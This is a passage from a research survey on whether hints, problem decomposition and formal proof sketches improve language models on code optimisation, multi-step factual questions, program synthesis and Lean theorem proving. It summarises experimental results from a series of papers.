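share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record time)

If the new record cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent's script takes nine, the agent has recovered 50% of the improvement. An unchanged script scores zero, and a slower one gets a negative score.

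Agents could receive pseudocode for the change, a description of it in words, a short paper about it, or a combination of these. DeepSeek R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. They tested four models with five search procedures, which differed in how an agent revised and debugged its earlier scripts. Each agent could spend up to twenty hours running its scripts.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows each model's lowest and highest averages among the five procedures.

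| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Description in words | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Describing the improvement in words helped o3-mini little, but giving it pseudocode helped a lot. Pseudocode is closer to a finished program, so this suggests that turning the idea into code was harder for o3-mini than understanding the goal.

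DeepSeek R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted the complicated changes in the hints and produced faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the script almost unchanged. R1 did much better with all three hints together. Adding the other hints to the pseudocode usually lowered o3-mini's score.

A script can also run without errors and still fail to carry out the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts crashed least often but recovered little of the speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scripts crashed most often, although some of the working ones were much faster than the originals.

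Extra documentation didn't appear to help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new for the models to know. When the researchers added an explanation of the tool with examples, scores on that record fell slightly, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1.

Mistakes also carried over from one task to the next. In a separate test, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of the human ones. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60% of the second.

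These hints are summaries, so some failures may be due to details they leave out. All four models are from early 2025, and current agents would probably score much higher. But their scores would be harder to interpret, because newer models may have seen the record-breaking scripts in training.

### When execution is the obstacle

Execution is most clearly the obstacle when a model can produce the plan itself, for example as a working program, but still fails to carry it out step by step. This happens with the Tower of Hanoi, where each move is easy but there are so many that even a small error rate ruins most attempts. Repeating the plan doesn't help, but using a program, voting on each move or making the notation clearer can.

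In the speedrunning tasks, o3-mini gained little from a description of the idea and much more from pseudocode, which is evidence that it had trouble with execution. The difficulty there lay in making each change work rather than in the number of steps, so an agent might need help with the code itself.

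## Splitting questions and programs into parts

Splitting a problem into parts can help a model without giving it new information. For example, a question about the capitals of the European Union's founders already implies the sub-questions "Who were the founders?" and "What are their capitals?", so any gain from writing them out has to come from working through them. In the chain-of-steps model, checking every part produces an enormous gain, but usually nobody can tell whether a part is right until the whole is finished.

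### One question asked in three ways

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that each take several steps. The models answered from memory, without a search tool. A language model split each question into sub-questions, and the researchers checked every split by hand. Answering all the sub-questions correctly therefore gives the right final answer, so a bad split can't explain a model's mistakes.

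The question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" splits into three parts: listing the founding members, naming their capitals, and picking the northernmost one.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The original question | Germany |
| Assistive | All three sub-questions together, with a few worked examples of other questions | The six countries, their six capitals, and Berlin, in one reply |
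| Incremental | One sub-question per call, with its own earlier answers filled in | The six countries; then, in a new call, their capitals; then, in another, Berlin |

In the incremental condition, the model answers each sub-question without seeing the original question or the other parts. In a last call, it receives the whole chain of questions and answers and states the final answer, Germany.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers by model size, averaged over six question sets that count equally.

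| Models | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 19.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| One with 32 billion | 24.3 | 36.2 | 33.7 |
| Two with 70 to 72 billion | 36.2 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 66.0 |

The smaller models gained 9 to 12 percentage points from either form of decomposition. The three strongest models gained nothing on average, and did slightly worse when they answered the parts in separate calls.

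Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already break up such questions internally. The direct prompt may also exaggerate the contrast, because it allowed only a one-line answer. A model that doesn't reason beforehand then has no room to work out the intermediate facts. GPT-5.1, however, did reason before it answered.

The comparison only partly separates the effect of seeing a breakdown from the effect of answering its parts. In the assistive condition, unlike the direct one, the model sees the breakdown, writes down intermediate answers, and gets worked examples, so the gain could come from any of the three. The assistive and incremental conditions use the same sub-questions, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of answering each part in isolation. The strongest models scored 2.6 points lower when they did this, perhaps because it may be unclear which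 person or place a sub-question refers to when it appears alone.

The evidence would be more conclusive with two further conditions. In one, the model would see the sub-questions but write only the final answer. In the other, it would get no sub-questions but could write out any number of steps.

### Disagreement as a warning

Decomposition was more useful for detecting wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues asked each question directly and in parts, and had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the two answers differed. GPT-5.1's direct answers were wrong 82% of the time when they differed from its assistive (decomposed) answers.

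A simpler way to catch wrong answers is to ask the model whether it is sure. On one question set, this caught 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while comparing its two answers caught 90%. The comparison fails when a model makes the same mistake both ways. On another set, comparing answers caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's errors. Asking whether the model was sure worked better, and using both methods worked best.

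The comparison uses more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer, and a strong model may not need decomposition to identify its wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues also asked four models the direct question seven times and measured how well agreement among the answers separated right from wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement scored 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the decomposition method scored 0.73. Decomposition did better for the three smaller models.

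### Many programs from a few functions

Tests can show whether a whole program works, even if nobody can check its parts. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) uses this to search through many combinations of parts. A model first lists the functions a solution needs, each with a short description but no code. It then writes several versions of each function in separate calls. These calls include the descriptions of the other functions but not their code, so any version of one function can be combined with any version of another.

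Suppose a solution has three functions and the model writes four versions of each, for a total of 12 pieces of code. A complete program needs one version of each function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible programs. In general, n functions with m versions each give mⁿ programs from n × m pieces.

Suppose also that each version has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the model had written the same 12 pieces as four complete programs, the chance that at least one program was entirely right would be 41%. With recombination, each function needs only one right version among its four. The chance that all three functions have one is 82%, and in that case running the tests on all 64 programs will find one that works.

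Separately written functions might not work together. Decugis and colleagues examined 20 decompositions that had produced at least one working program. In 17 of them, the programs passed and failed exactly as they would if each version of a function were right or wrong on its own.

One copy of a model learned to split problems and another learned to write the functions, and both were rewarded according to whether the combined programs passed the tests. A problem could be split into at most six functions. With eight versions of each, those 48 versions can be combined into 262,144 programs. That is too many to run, so the system tested a sample of up to 4,096 per decomposition in the final evaluation.

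The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench contest problems that Qwen 2.5 7B solved when each method could generate the same number of tokens per problem. All methods except DecompRL write whole programs.

| Tokens per problem | Original model | Standard reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning for success within eight attempts | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
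| 5,000 | 16 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 40 | 41 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 39 | 44 | 46 | 48 |

Splitting helps only with a large token budget. At 500,000 tokens, DecompRL solves about six more of the 279 problems (two percentage points) than the best method in the table that writes whole programs. On the easy problems, it does worse than the original model.

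Equal numbers of tokens also don't mean equal computing time, because DecompRL runs far more programs for the same number of tokens. To produce 512 candidate programs for one problem, ordinary sampling generated about 198,000 tokens and DecompRL about 4,000. But running the candidates took most of the time and took equally long for both methods, so the total fell only from about 14,000 seconds with ordinary sampling to 11,900 with DecompRL. When the researchers spread the work over many processors, DecompRL was between 1.3 and 3.6 times as fast as ordinary sampling, depending on the mix of hardware.

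The gain also depends on training. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, the original Qwen model solved 14% of problems by writing whole programs and 11% by splitting them. After DecompRL training, it solved 18%. Decugis and colleagues think models have had little practice at writing programs in parts. During training, the model also gradually wrote fewer functions per problem, which undermines the method because a program with only one function has no parts to recombine.

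### Sub-goals that suit the solver

A split can be correct and still not suit the model that has to solve the parts. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small tasks in which a system must find a program from examples of its input and output. In one task, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. A correct program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the intermediate lists are [7, −1, 2, −2, −1] and [7, 2].

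The system consists of two small neural networks, a decomposer and a solver. The decomposer predicts the next intermediate list, which serves as a sub-goal. The solver reads the current list and the sub-goal and writes one operation, such as "subtract 2 from every number". The system runs the operation, adds the result to what it has, and repeats until it reaches the required output.

Researchers usually train such a decomposer to imitate the correct sub-goals, which are the intermediate lists produced by the program they made the task from. Zenkner and colleagues also rewarded the decomposer for sub-goals that made their solver more likely to write the correct next operation. They did not change the solver during this training.

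They compared the two decomposers on Deepcoder and Lambdabeam, two sets of list-processing tasks. The figures are percentages.

| | Deepcoder, imitation only | Deepcoder, fitted to solver | Lambdabeam, imitation only | Lambdabeam, fitted to solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal exactly correct | 79.2 | 31.7 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| Solver writes the correct next operation | 73.0 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
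| Whole task solved | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Whole task solved, programs longer than in training | 33.3 | 40.7 | 28.5 | 32.5 |

The fitted decomposer matched the correct sub-goals less than half as often, yet it solved more tasks. Exact matching is a poor measure of a sub-goal's usefulness because some near misses are useless and some large deviations do no harm. In the example above, a decomposer trained only to imitate might predict [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so the prediction scores fairly well under imitation training. But no operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers, 0 and −1.

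A wrong sub-goal can also lead the solver to the right operation. The mistake then has no effect, because the system never compares the operation's result with the sub-goal. The sub-goal works as a cue, and the additional reward trains the decomposer to give cues that this particular solver can use.

Correct sub-goals still work best overall. When Zenkner and colleagues gave them to the same solver, it solved 94.7% of the standard Deepcoder tasks and 89.6% of the Lambdabeam ones. The fitted decomposer succeeds mostly because its mistakes do less harm than the imitator's, not because it finds better splits.

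However, the fitted system solved some tasks that the solver failed even with correct sub-goals, an average of 63 out of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 out of 2,000 on Lambdabeam. Nearly all of these solutions differed from the tasks' original programs. In one case, the original program took five steps, three of which subtracted one list from another. The solver couldn't reproduce those steps, but with the fitted sub-goals it found a four-step program based on multiplication.

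The solver's training may exaggerate the benefit of fitting. The solver learned to write the next operation from the final output, and only later received sub-goals instead. Exedec, an earlier system whose solver learned from correct sub-goals, did not differ significantly from the fitted system on the standard Deepcoder tasks, but it did worse on longer Deepcoder programs and on Lambdabeam.

In a third set of tasks, which involve text, the parts have to come in a fixed order, so there is only one way to split each task and fitting the split to the solver can't help. As Zenkner and colleagues had predicted, both decomposers solved the same share of these tasks, 94.1%.

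Language models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On 200 Deepcoder tasks, splitting raised the number solved from 5 to 15 for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 14 to 12 for Qwen2.5-14B. After training on such tasks, Llama solved 56. Additional imitation training raised that to 61, while the same amount of training with the solver's feedback raised it to 69. This was a single run, so the gap of eight tasks is weak evidence that feedback helps more than imitation.

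### When the parts are easier than the whole

Whether splitting helps depends on how often a model gets the parts and the whole wrong. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, prove that combined answers are more accurate than direct ones whenever

ε + ξ < d

Here ε is the probability that the model gets at least one part wrong, ξ is the probability that correct parts still combine into a wrong answer, and d is the probability that the direct answer is wrong. All three must refer to the same set of problems. Combined answers can still be better than direct ones when the condition fails, because two mistakes sometimes cancel out.

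Splitting helped greatly on one of their tasks. They trained a small model to apply one or two functions to a string of letters. One function puts hyphens between the letters, so that "kqz" becomes "k-q-z", and another moves the first character to the end, which gives "-q-zk". The researchers then gave the model chains of five functions. It never produced a correct answer in a training run of 80 million generated tokens when it had to work through the whole chain in one go. With a separate call for each function, applied to the model's own previous output, 77% of its solutions were fully correct.

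Splitting a problem can make a model less accurate if the rule for combining the parts is wrong. To add 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits, a model would calculate 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both sums are right, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule ignores the carried 1. Greater accuracy on the parts can't fix this. A model that usually adds four-digit numbers correctly would do better without the split.

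Even with a sound rule, a strong model can do worse answering a question in parts than answering it directly. In Madhwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 was wrong on about 27% of questions when it answered directly and on 31% when it answered the sub-questions in separate calls.

Shin and colleagues mainly use combined answers to train a model to solve the whole problem directly. On multi-step factual questions with supporting passages, 45% of the first combined answers were right for a model with two billion parameters and 65% for one with nine billion. Training on combined answers improved both models, while training on their own direct answers barely helped.

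### Three ways decomposition fails

Splitting a question into parts can't supply a fact the model lacks, because one of the parts still requires that fact. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from the one it gave after the question was split, both were wrong 67% of the time. Splitting corrected a wrong answer in 15% of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18%. One question was about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 correctly identified Lahore but gave its area as 159 square kilometres when it answered directly and 1,772 when it answered in parts. The reference answer is 310.

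Breaking a question into parts can help when a model knows the facts but fails to put them together. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how many more career home runs one baseball player had hit than another, without naming either player. When it answered directly, it gave 142. When it worked through the question in parts, it identified Willie Mays with 660 and Jackie Robinson with 141, and subtracted to get the correct answer of 519.

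Splitting a question can also fail because a mistake in one part carries into the next. When asked directly when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date. When the question was split into parts, it named the wrong artist and then gave that artist's date of birth. In the European Union question, a model that wrongly lists Denmark as a founder will then choose Copenhagen. In the incremental condition, it also wouldn't see the original question while answering the later sub-questions, so it would have little chance to notice the mistake.

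The damage from such errors depends on whether they fall on the same problems. Shin and colleagues give the example of ten parts that are each 90% accurate. If all the errors fall on the same tenth of the problems, 90% of the combined answers are right. If each part fails on a different tenth, no combined answer is right. If the errors are independent, 35% are right.

In their experiment with routes through a chain of rooms, the final results depended heavily on how accurate the model was on single rooms at the start. A model that initially solved 79.9% of single rooms solved only 19.4% of chains of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training on its own combined routes. A model that started at 99.4% reached 80.9%. DecompRL is less vulnerable to such errors because it keeps several versions of each function, so a good version can still end up in a working program when another version is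 bad.

A useful split may itself contain the missing idea, as it did in the school contest problem about n + 5 and n³ + 5. The prompt that Decugis and colleagues use to ask for decompositions contains another example, the problem of counting the pairs in a list in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. The list [2, 4, 1, 3, 5] has three such pairs: (2, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 3).

One obvious split uses one function to check a single pair and another to go through all the pairs. The program would be correct, but a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion pairs, so it would be far too slow for a contest. Writing and recombining more versions of these two functions wouldn't help, because the program would still have to go through every pair.

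The split in the prompt is based on merge sort. The program divides the list into halves, sorts each half while counting the pairs inside it, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first remaining numbers. Each number taken from the right half forms a pair with every number remaining in the left half. With [2, 4] and [1, 3, 5], the program takes 1 while 2 and 4 remain, which makes two pairs, and later takes 3 while 4 remains, which makes one more.

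The decomposition therefore includes a function that merges two sorted lists and counts the pairs as it merges. Writing that function is fairly routine once someone has described it. But a model that has to make the split itself would include such a function only if it had already found that the pairs can be counted during the merge.

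## Proof sketches in machine-checked mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a precise computer language, and it can check each part of a proof before the whole is finished. Most of the research below uses Lean, in which a person or a model states a theorem and writes its proof as a series of commands. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step against the rules of logic. The proof fails if any step is wrong, and a proof that passes is correct even if it looks odd.

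Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which makes it temporarily accept a statement without a proof, so an author can write the structure of a proof first and fill the gaps later.

### A theorem with two gaps

The school contest problem about n + 5 and n³ + 5 depends on one fact: if n + 5 divides n³ + 5, it also divides 120. A Lean sketch of that fact could look like this:

```
theorem divides_120 (n : ℤ) (h : n + 5 ∣ n^3 + 5) : n + 5 ∣ 120 := by
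  have h1 : 120 = (n + 5) * (n^2 - 5*n + 25) - (n^3 + 5) := by sorry
  have h2 : n + 5 ∣ (n + 5) * (n^2 - 5*n + 25) := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact dvd_sub h2 h
```

The first line states the theorem for any integer n. Each line that begins with "have" introduces a lemma (an intermediate statement) without proving it. The last two lines derive the theorem from the lemmas. They replace 120 with the right-hand side of h1, which is a difference of two multiples of n + 5 and so is also a multiple of n + 5.

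Lean can check those last two lines before anyone has proved either lemma. Both lemmas are easy to prove here. A command that multiplies out both sides proves h1, and a standard library fact proves h2.

A sketch like this gives the solver a hint, the key equation, and splits the proof into parts that can be attempted and checked separately. How much the hint helps depends on who wrote the sketch, since one that the solver wrote without seeing a solution contains no outside information.

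### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for language models in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. They used Isabelle, another proof assistant, because it came with a strong automated prover called Sledgehammer. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Codex, a programming model, then turns the draft into a formal sketch with gaps. Finally, Sledgehammer, helped by eleven standard proof commands, tries to fill every gap.

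The test set was half of MiniF2F, a collection of school contest problems stated formally. Each theorem already includes the answer, so a draft can't leak it.

| Method | Share of 244 problems proved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Sketches written without a draft | 34.0% |
| Sketches from drafts by the 540-billion-parameter model Minerva | 38.9% |
| Sketches from human proofs | 39.3% |
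| Complete formal proofs from human proofs, with no gaps for the prover | 30.3% |

Using Minerva's drafts instead of human proofs changed the result by only one problem. Using no draft lowered the score by only 5.3 percentage points from the human-proof level. Most of the improvement over the automated prover therefore came from having Codex propose intermediate statements, even without a solution to work from.

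Making Codex write every detail lowered its score by 9 points. Codex had up to a hundred tries per problem in all of these conditions, but across all 488 MiniF2F problems, seven sketches per problem led to as many proofs as a hundred attempts at complete proofs.

Incorrect drafts could still lead to valid formal proofs. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had done so and found errors in 21. Five of those 21 were nonsense that only restated the conclusion. The automated prover had found a proof largely by itself in 13 of the 21 cases, and Codex had corrected or skipped the bad steps in the other eight. With only an informal outline, a reader would have had to notice those errors.

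The automated prover solved one problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) using a sketch based on a Minerva draft, but not using any sketch based on the human proof. The human proof may have skipped steps that the prover couldn't fill in, much as expert editorials sometimes left work for the programmer.

### Language models fill the gaps

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the automated prover with a language model. The large general model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sketches in Lean, and a specialised prover with seven billion parameters attempted the lemmas. When attempting each lemma, the prover could assume the earlier ones.

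Ren and colleagues then collected problems that the small prover had failed to solve whole but for which it had proved every lemma. Joining the lemma proofs gave complete proofs for hundreds of these problems. These are direct cases of a solver succeeding with a sketch after failing without one. But the sketches came from a much larger model, so they may have supplied ideas as well as splitting the problems into smaller tasks. Ren and colleagues also don't report how many of the problems the small prover would have solved with more attempts at the whole proof.

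The joined proofs became training data for a new model that writes the sketch and details together. Early in training, the model often left the planned lemmas out of its final proof. Penalising these omissions improved accuracy, especially on theorems with many steps. The largest version proved 88.9% of the MiniF2F test problems within 8,192 attempts each. It proved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam, a hard North American contest for undergraduates.

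*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) cites a human check which found that reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language. The best public Lean provers at the time could solve 13%, so a lack of ideas was probably not the main obstacle on this benchmark.

### One full loop

Hilbert, a system that Varambally developed with colleagues at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, combines a general model with a specialised Lean prover and can split lemmas again. It works as follows:

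1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If all four fail, the general model searches Lean's mathematical library for useful facts and writes a detailed informal proof.
3. The general model turns that proof into a sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and the model repairs any errors.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma.
5. If a lemma survives all four, the general model judges whether it is true and properly stated. If it finds a fault, it revises the sketch, and the new lemmas go through the same steps.
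6. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages to correct it.
7. If that fails too, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and splits it, down to a maximum of five levels.

The sketch above shows how a lemma can fail for a reason unrelated to the mathematical idea. The contest problem concerns positive integers, so a model might declare n as a natural number. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 5 equals 0. For n = 1, the right-hand side of h1 would then be 6 × 25 − 6 = 144, and the lemma would be false. Lean would still accept a sketch built on it, because the lemma has not yet been proved. The prover would fail four times, the general model would have to find the cause, and the revised sketch would state the equation for integers. Varambally and colleagues list this kind of subtraction and missing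 assumptions among the common faults in Hilbert's lemmas.

### Removing the splitting

Hilbert's best version used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover. It proved 75% of the MiniF2F problems with no splitting, 98.4% with two levels of splitting and 99.2% with five.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because the 75% comes from only four attempts per problem. With 8,192 attempts at whole proofs, the same prover reached 92.2%. That leaves 19 problems unsolved, compared with two for Hilbert, which needed at most about 11,300 model calls on a problem. The calls aren't equal in size, and many went to the stronger general model, but splitting found proofs that thousands of whole-proof attempts had missed.

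On PutnamBench the gap was much wider. Hilbert proved 462 of 660 problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2, correcting its own errors, had proved 86 of 644. But when Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert proved only 88. The procedure and the prover were the same, so splitting problems helped little on this benchmark without a model that could write good sketches and repair them.

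*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects better because it uses one general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for everything. The system first tries to prove a theorem directly, using Lean's error messages to make corrections. If that fails, it writes an informal plan, turns the plan into a sketch and works on the lemmas in the same way. It stores every lemma in a shared network, so a result from an abandoned plan can be reused in another. The paper tests the system on 60 olympiad-style problems, half "Basic" and half "Advanced".

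| What Gemini 3.1 Pro did | Basic, of 30 | Advanced, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 128 complete proofs | 6 | 1 |
| The same, with a correct informal proof supplied | 6 | 1 |
| Wrote one proof and revised it up to 20 times after error messages | 11 | – |
| Used sketches and lemmas, without sharing lemmas between plans | 22 | 12 |
| Used the full system | 25 | 17 |

Giving the model a correct informal proof didn't help it solve any additional problems. Its success rate per attempt on the Advanced set rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The full system did far better using only informal proofs it wrote itself, so the model's main difficulty was writing a long Lean proof without a mistake rather than coming up with ideas.

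The versions in the table used different amounts of compute, and the full system had two attempts at each problem. But removing only the shared lemmas reduced the number of problems solved by eight. Every version left almost all the geometry problems unsolved. Olympiad geometry is hard to write in Lean without special tools, which a better plan doesn't provide.

### When a supplied solution lowered the score

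*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) reports that providing natural-language solutions lowered the percentage of problems proved. The study tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older specialised model, on 425 problems with up to 3,200 attempts at each.

| What the model wrote or received | Basic version | Version with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code only | 47.0 | 49.8 |
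| Lean code with its own explanatory comments | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| The same, with a solution supplied | 49.2 | 51.2 |

Adding the solution reduced the number of problems solved by about six in one version and two in the other. Both models still did better than when they wrote only Lean code. The harm is therefore small, and appears only in comparison with a model that explains its own steps.

The solutions helped surprisingly little. Yu and colleagues had chosen the problems so that the version with reinforcement learning could prove about half of them within 32 attempts. Even with a solution and a hundred times as many attempts, it proved barely more than half.

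They attribute this to informal solutions omitting parameters and case distinctions that Lean commands need. They suspect that the steps people use in ordinary mathematics don't match those available in Lean. They also found that the models' next-word predictions were much less certain when the prompt included a solution.

The main example doesn't support this explanation well, because the supplied solution is wrong. The task is to prove that no integers satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. The solution relies on the claim that x³ + y⁴ is never a multiple of 7, but x = −1 and y = 1 give 0. Adding detail could not have turned that outline into a proof. Without the outline, the model used remainders after division by 13, where cubes leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12 and fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. None of the twenty possible sums leaves a remainder of 7, so the proof works.

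Another solution in the paper, meant to prove that some number is a sum of 2,017 squares in at least 2,017 ways, is too vague to follow. Its only argument is that the large number of combinations makes this feasible. At least some of the harm may come from bad solutions rather than from the gap between ordinary language and Lean.

The explanation partly holds for later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing from correct informal proofs when it had to write the Lean proof in one go, which fits the idea that the missing details are the obstacle. But the proofs didn't lower its score either. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports a test on 21 FormalMATH problems in which three general models first wrote a proof in ordinary language. Two solved three more problems this way, and the third solved four more. The models wrote these proofs themselves, so the result is consistent with the older experiment,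 where explanatory comments helped. On one integral, all three models found the right argument but still left a "sorry" in the final file.

Providing a solution stops being harmful when a system turns it into a sketch and can revise that sketch. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) starts from a blueprint, a network of definitions and lemmas that leads to the theorem. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it proved 75.6% of PutnamBench from the formal statements alone. When it also received natural-language proofs for the harder problems, the total rose to 88.8%. The gain is about 89 problems, far more than the handful by which the older models differed, though some of it may come from the additional runs.

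### What the checker adds

An informal outline can fail because a step is false or because the steps don't add up to a solution. A sketch that Lean has accepted can't have the second problem, because proving all its lemmas proves the theorem. In the condition that Shin and colleagues derived for decomposition, this means that ξ, the chance that correct parts combine into a wrong answer, is zero.

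The proof checker also verifies each lemma separately and reliably, which is a condition for the large savings in the chain-of-steps model. A correct proof of one lemma stays correct even if the proofs of others fail. *Seed-Prover* (2025) uses this by keeping lemmas as separate statements, so the system can combine lemmas from different attempts.

*Eureka* (2026) describes a public service for Lean proofs that completed 83.4% of its test entries in the first recorded run, and 94.2% after it restarted from its saved work. On two olympiad sets, the number of solved problems rose from 5 to 22 out of 24. The restarts also gave the service more time, so the saved proofs don't account for the whole gain.

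### True but useless lemmas

Lean can't check whether a sketch makes a problem easier. In the example about 120, a model could introduce the lemma that n + 5 divides 5n + 25, which is true and easy to prove but doesn't help prove the theorem. Worse, the model could state "n + 5 divides 120" as its only lemma and derive the theorem from it in one step, and Lean would accept that sketch too.

Real systems produce circular proof sketches in less obvious ways. While working on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, LEAP replaced some terms with their definitions to get a new lemma. It then proposed another lemma that put the original terms back, which returned it to the statement it had started from. Without a reviewer, the system counted this as progress and repeated the circle until its budget ran out.

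LEAP normally has a language model review each sketch and reject lemmas that are irrelevant or no simpler than the goal. LEAP proved A5 within two runs with the reviewer but failed eight times without it. Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer only for that problem, which they chose because it was among the hardest, so it is unknown how much the reviewer usually helps.

A failed proof attempt also doesn't show whether a lemma is false or just hard. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to write sketches. Lean checks each sketch's structure, and a language model tries to refute each lemma in ordinary language, which takes less compute than refuting it formally. A single false lemma is enough for the sketch to be rejected. The language model also judges whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem and break it into small enough steps.

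A proof sketch should divide a theorem into steps that are easier to prove in Lean. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a model reviews the informal plan before any sketch is written, and it is told to ignore mathematical elegance and estimate how hard each step will be to code. Similarly, in the programming experiments of Zenkner and colleagues, the best sub-goals were those that suited the solver.

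Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. When Yu and colleagues built their benchmark, twelve experts at the level of olympiad medallists reviewed formal statements that had already passed Lean and a panel of language models, and kept 72% of them. One rejected version of a problem about friendships among 30 students left out the condition that each student has at most five friends, so a valid proof of it would have proved a different theorem.

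### Sketches for the strongest models

PutnamBench no longer distinguishes between the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several that had reported proofs of all 672 problems by the end of September 2026. Eureka proved 670 using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model not specially trained for the task.

It is less clear how much explicit sketches contributed to these results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Eureka* reports that a basic loop, in which a model writes Lean code and revises it after each check, later solved the same nine, though it used more computing on the hardest. LEAP also solved them, without reference proofs. A more elaborate method was therefore not strictly necessary for these problems. But AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all nine, so they can't show whether the basic loop would fail on others.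 A strong model in a basic loop can also introduce lemmas without being told to.

Sketches are still clearly useful when a proof is too long to write in one piece. *LeanMarathon* (2026) turns research papers on Erdős problems, which contain complete informal proofs, into blueprints. It formalised all seven target theorems from two papers in about 27,000 lines of Lean, divided into 302 separately proved parts. Aristotle, a commercial prover that had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

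Much of the work remained after the informal proofs were written. In one of LEAP's own projects, formalizing a 20-page argument about part of a graph problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth took more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Although the idea was known from the start, the system still had to find a way to divide the proof into lemmas small enough for the model to prove.

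## Outlines that models write themselves

The proof systems in the previous section wrote their own sketches, but Lean rejected any sketch that didn't lead to the theorem. In most other fields, nothing checks an outline before the model follows it, so whether a self-written outline helps depends on how well the model can write one.

A model can produce an outline by condensing a known solution to its key steps or by foreseeing those steps from the problem alone. In the school contest problem about n + 5 and n³ + 5, one short solution uses the fact that n + 5 divides n³ + 125, so if it also divides n³ + 5, it must divide the difference, 120. This solution is easy to condense to "compare n³ + 5 with n³ + 125." A model that sees only the problem has to think of 125, and it could just as well start by testing small values of n or trying to factor n³ + 5.

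### Condensing is the easier task

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) tested condensed solutions on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o made 1,000 attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept the problems it solved at least once. A language model then described a working program in words, at several lengths. GPT-4o-mini was much more accurate when given these descriptions. Even descriptions of ten tokens, barely enough to name an algorithm, improved its accuracy, and longer ones improved it more.

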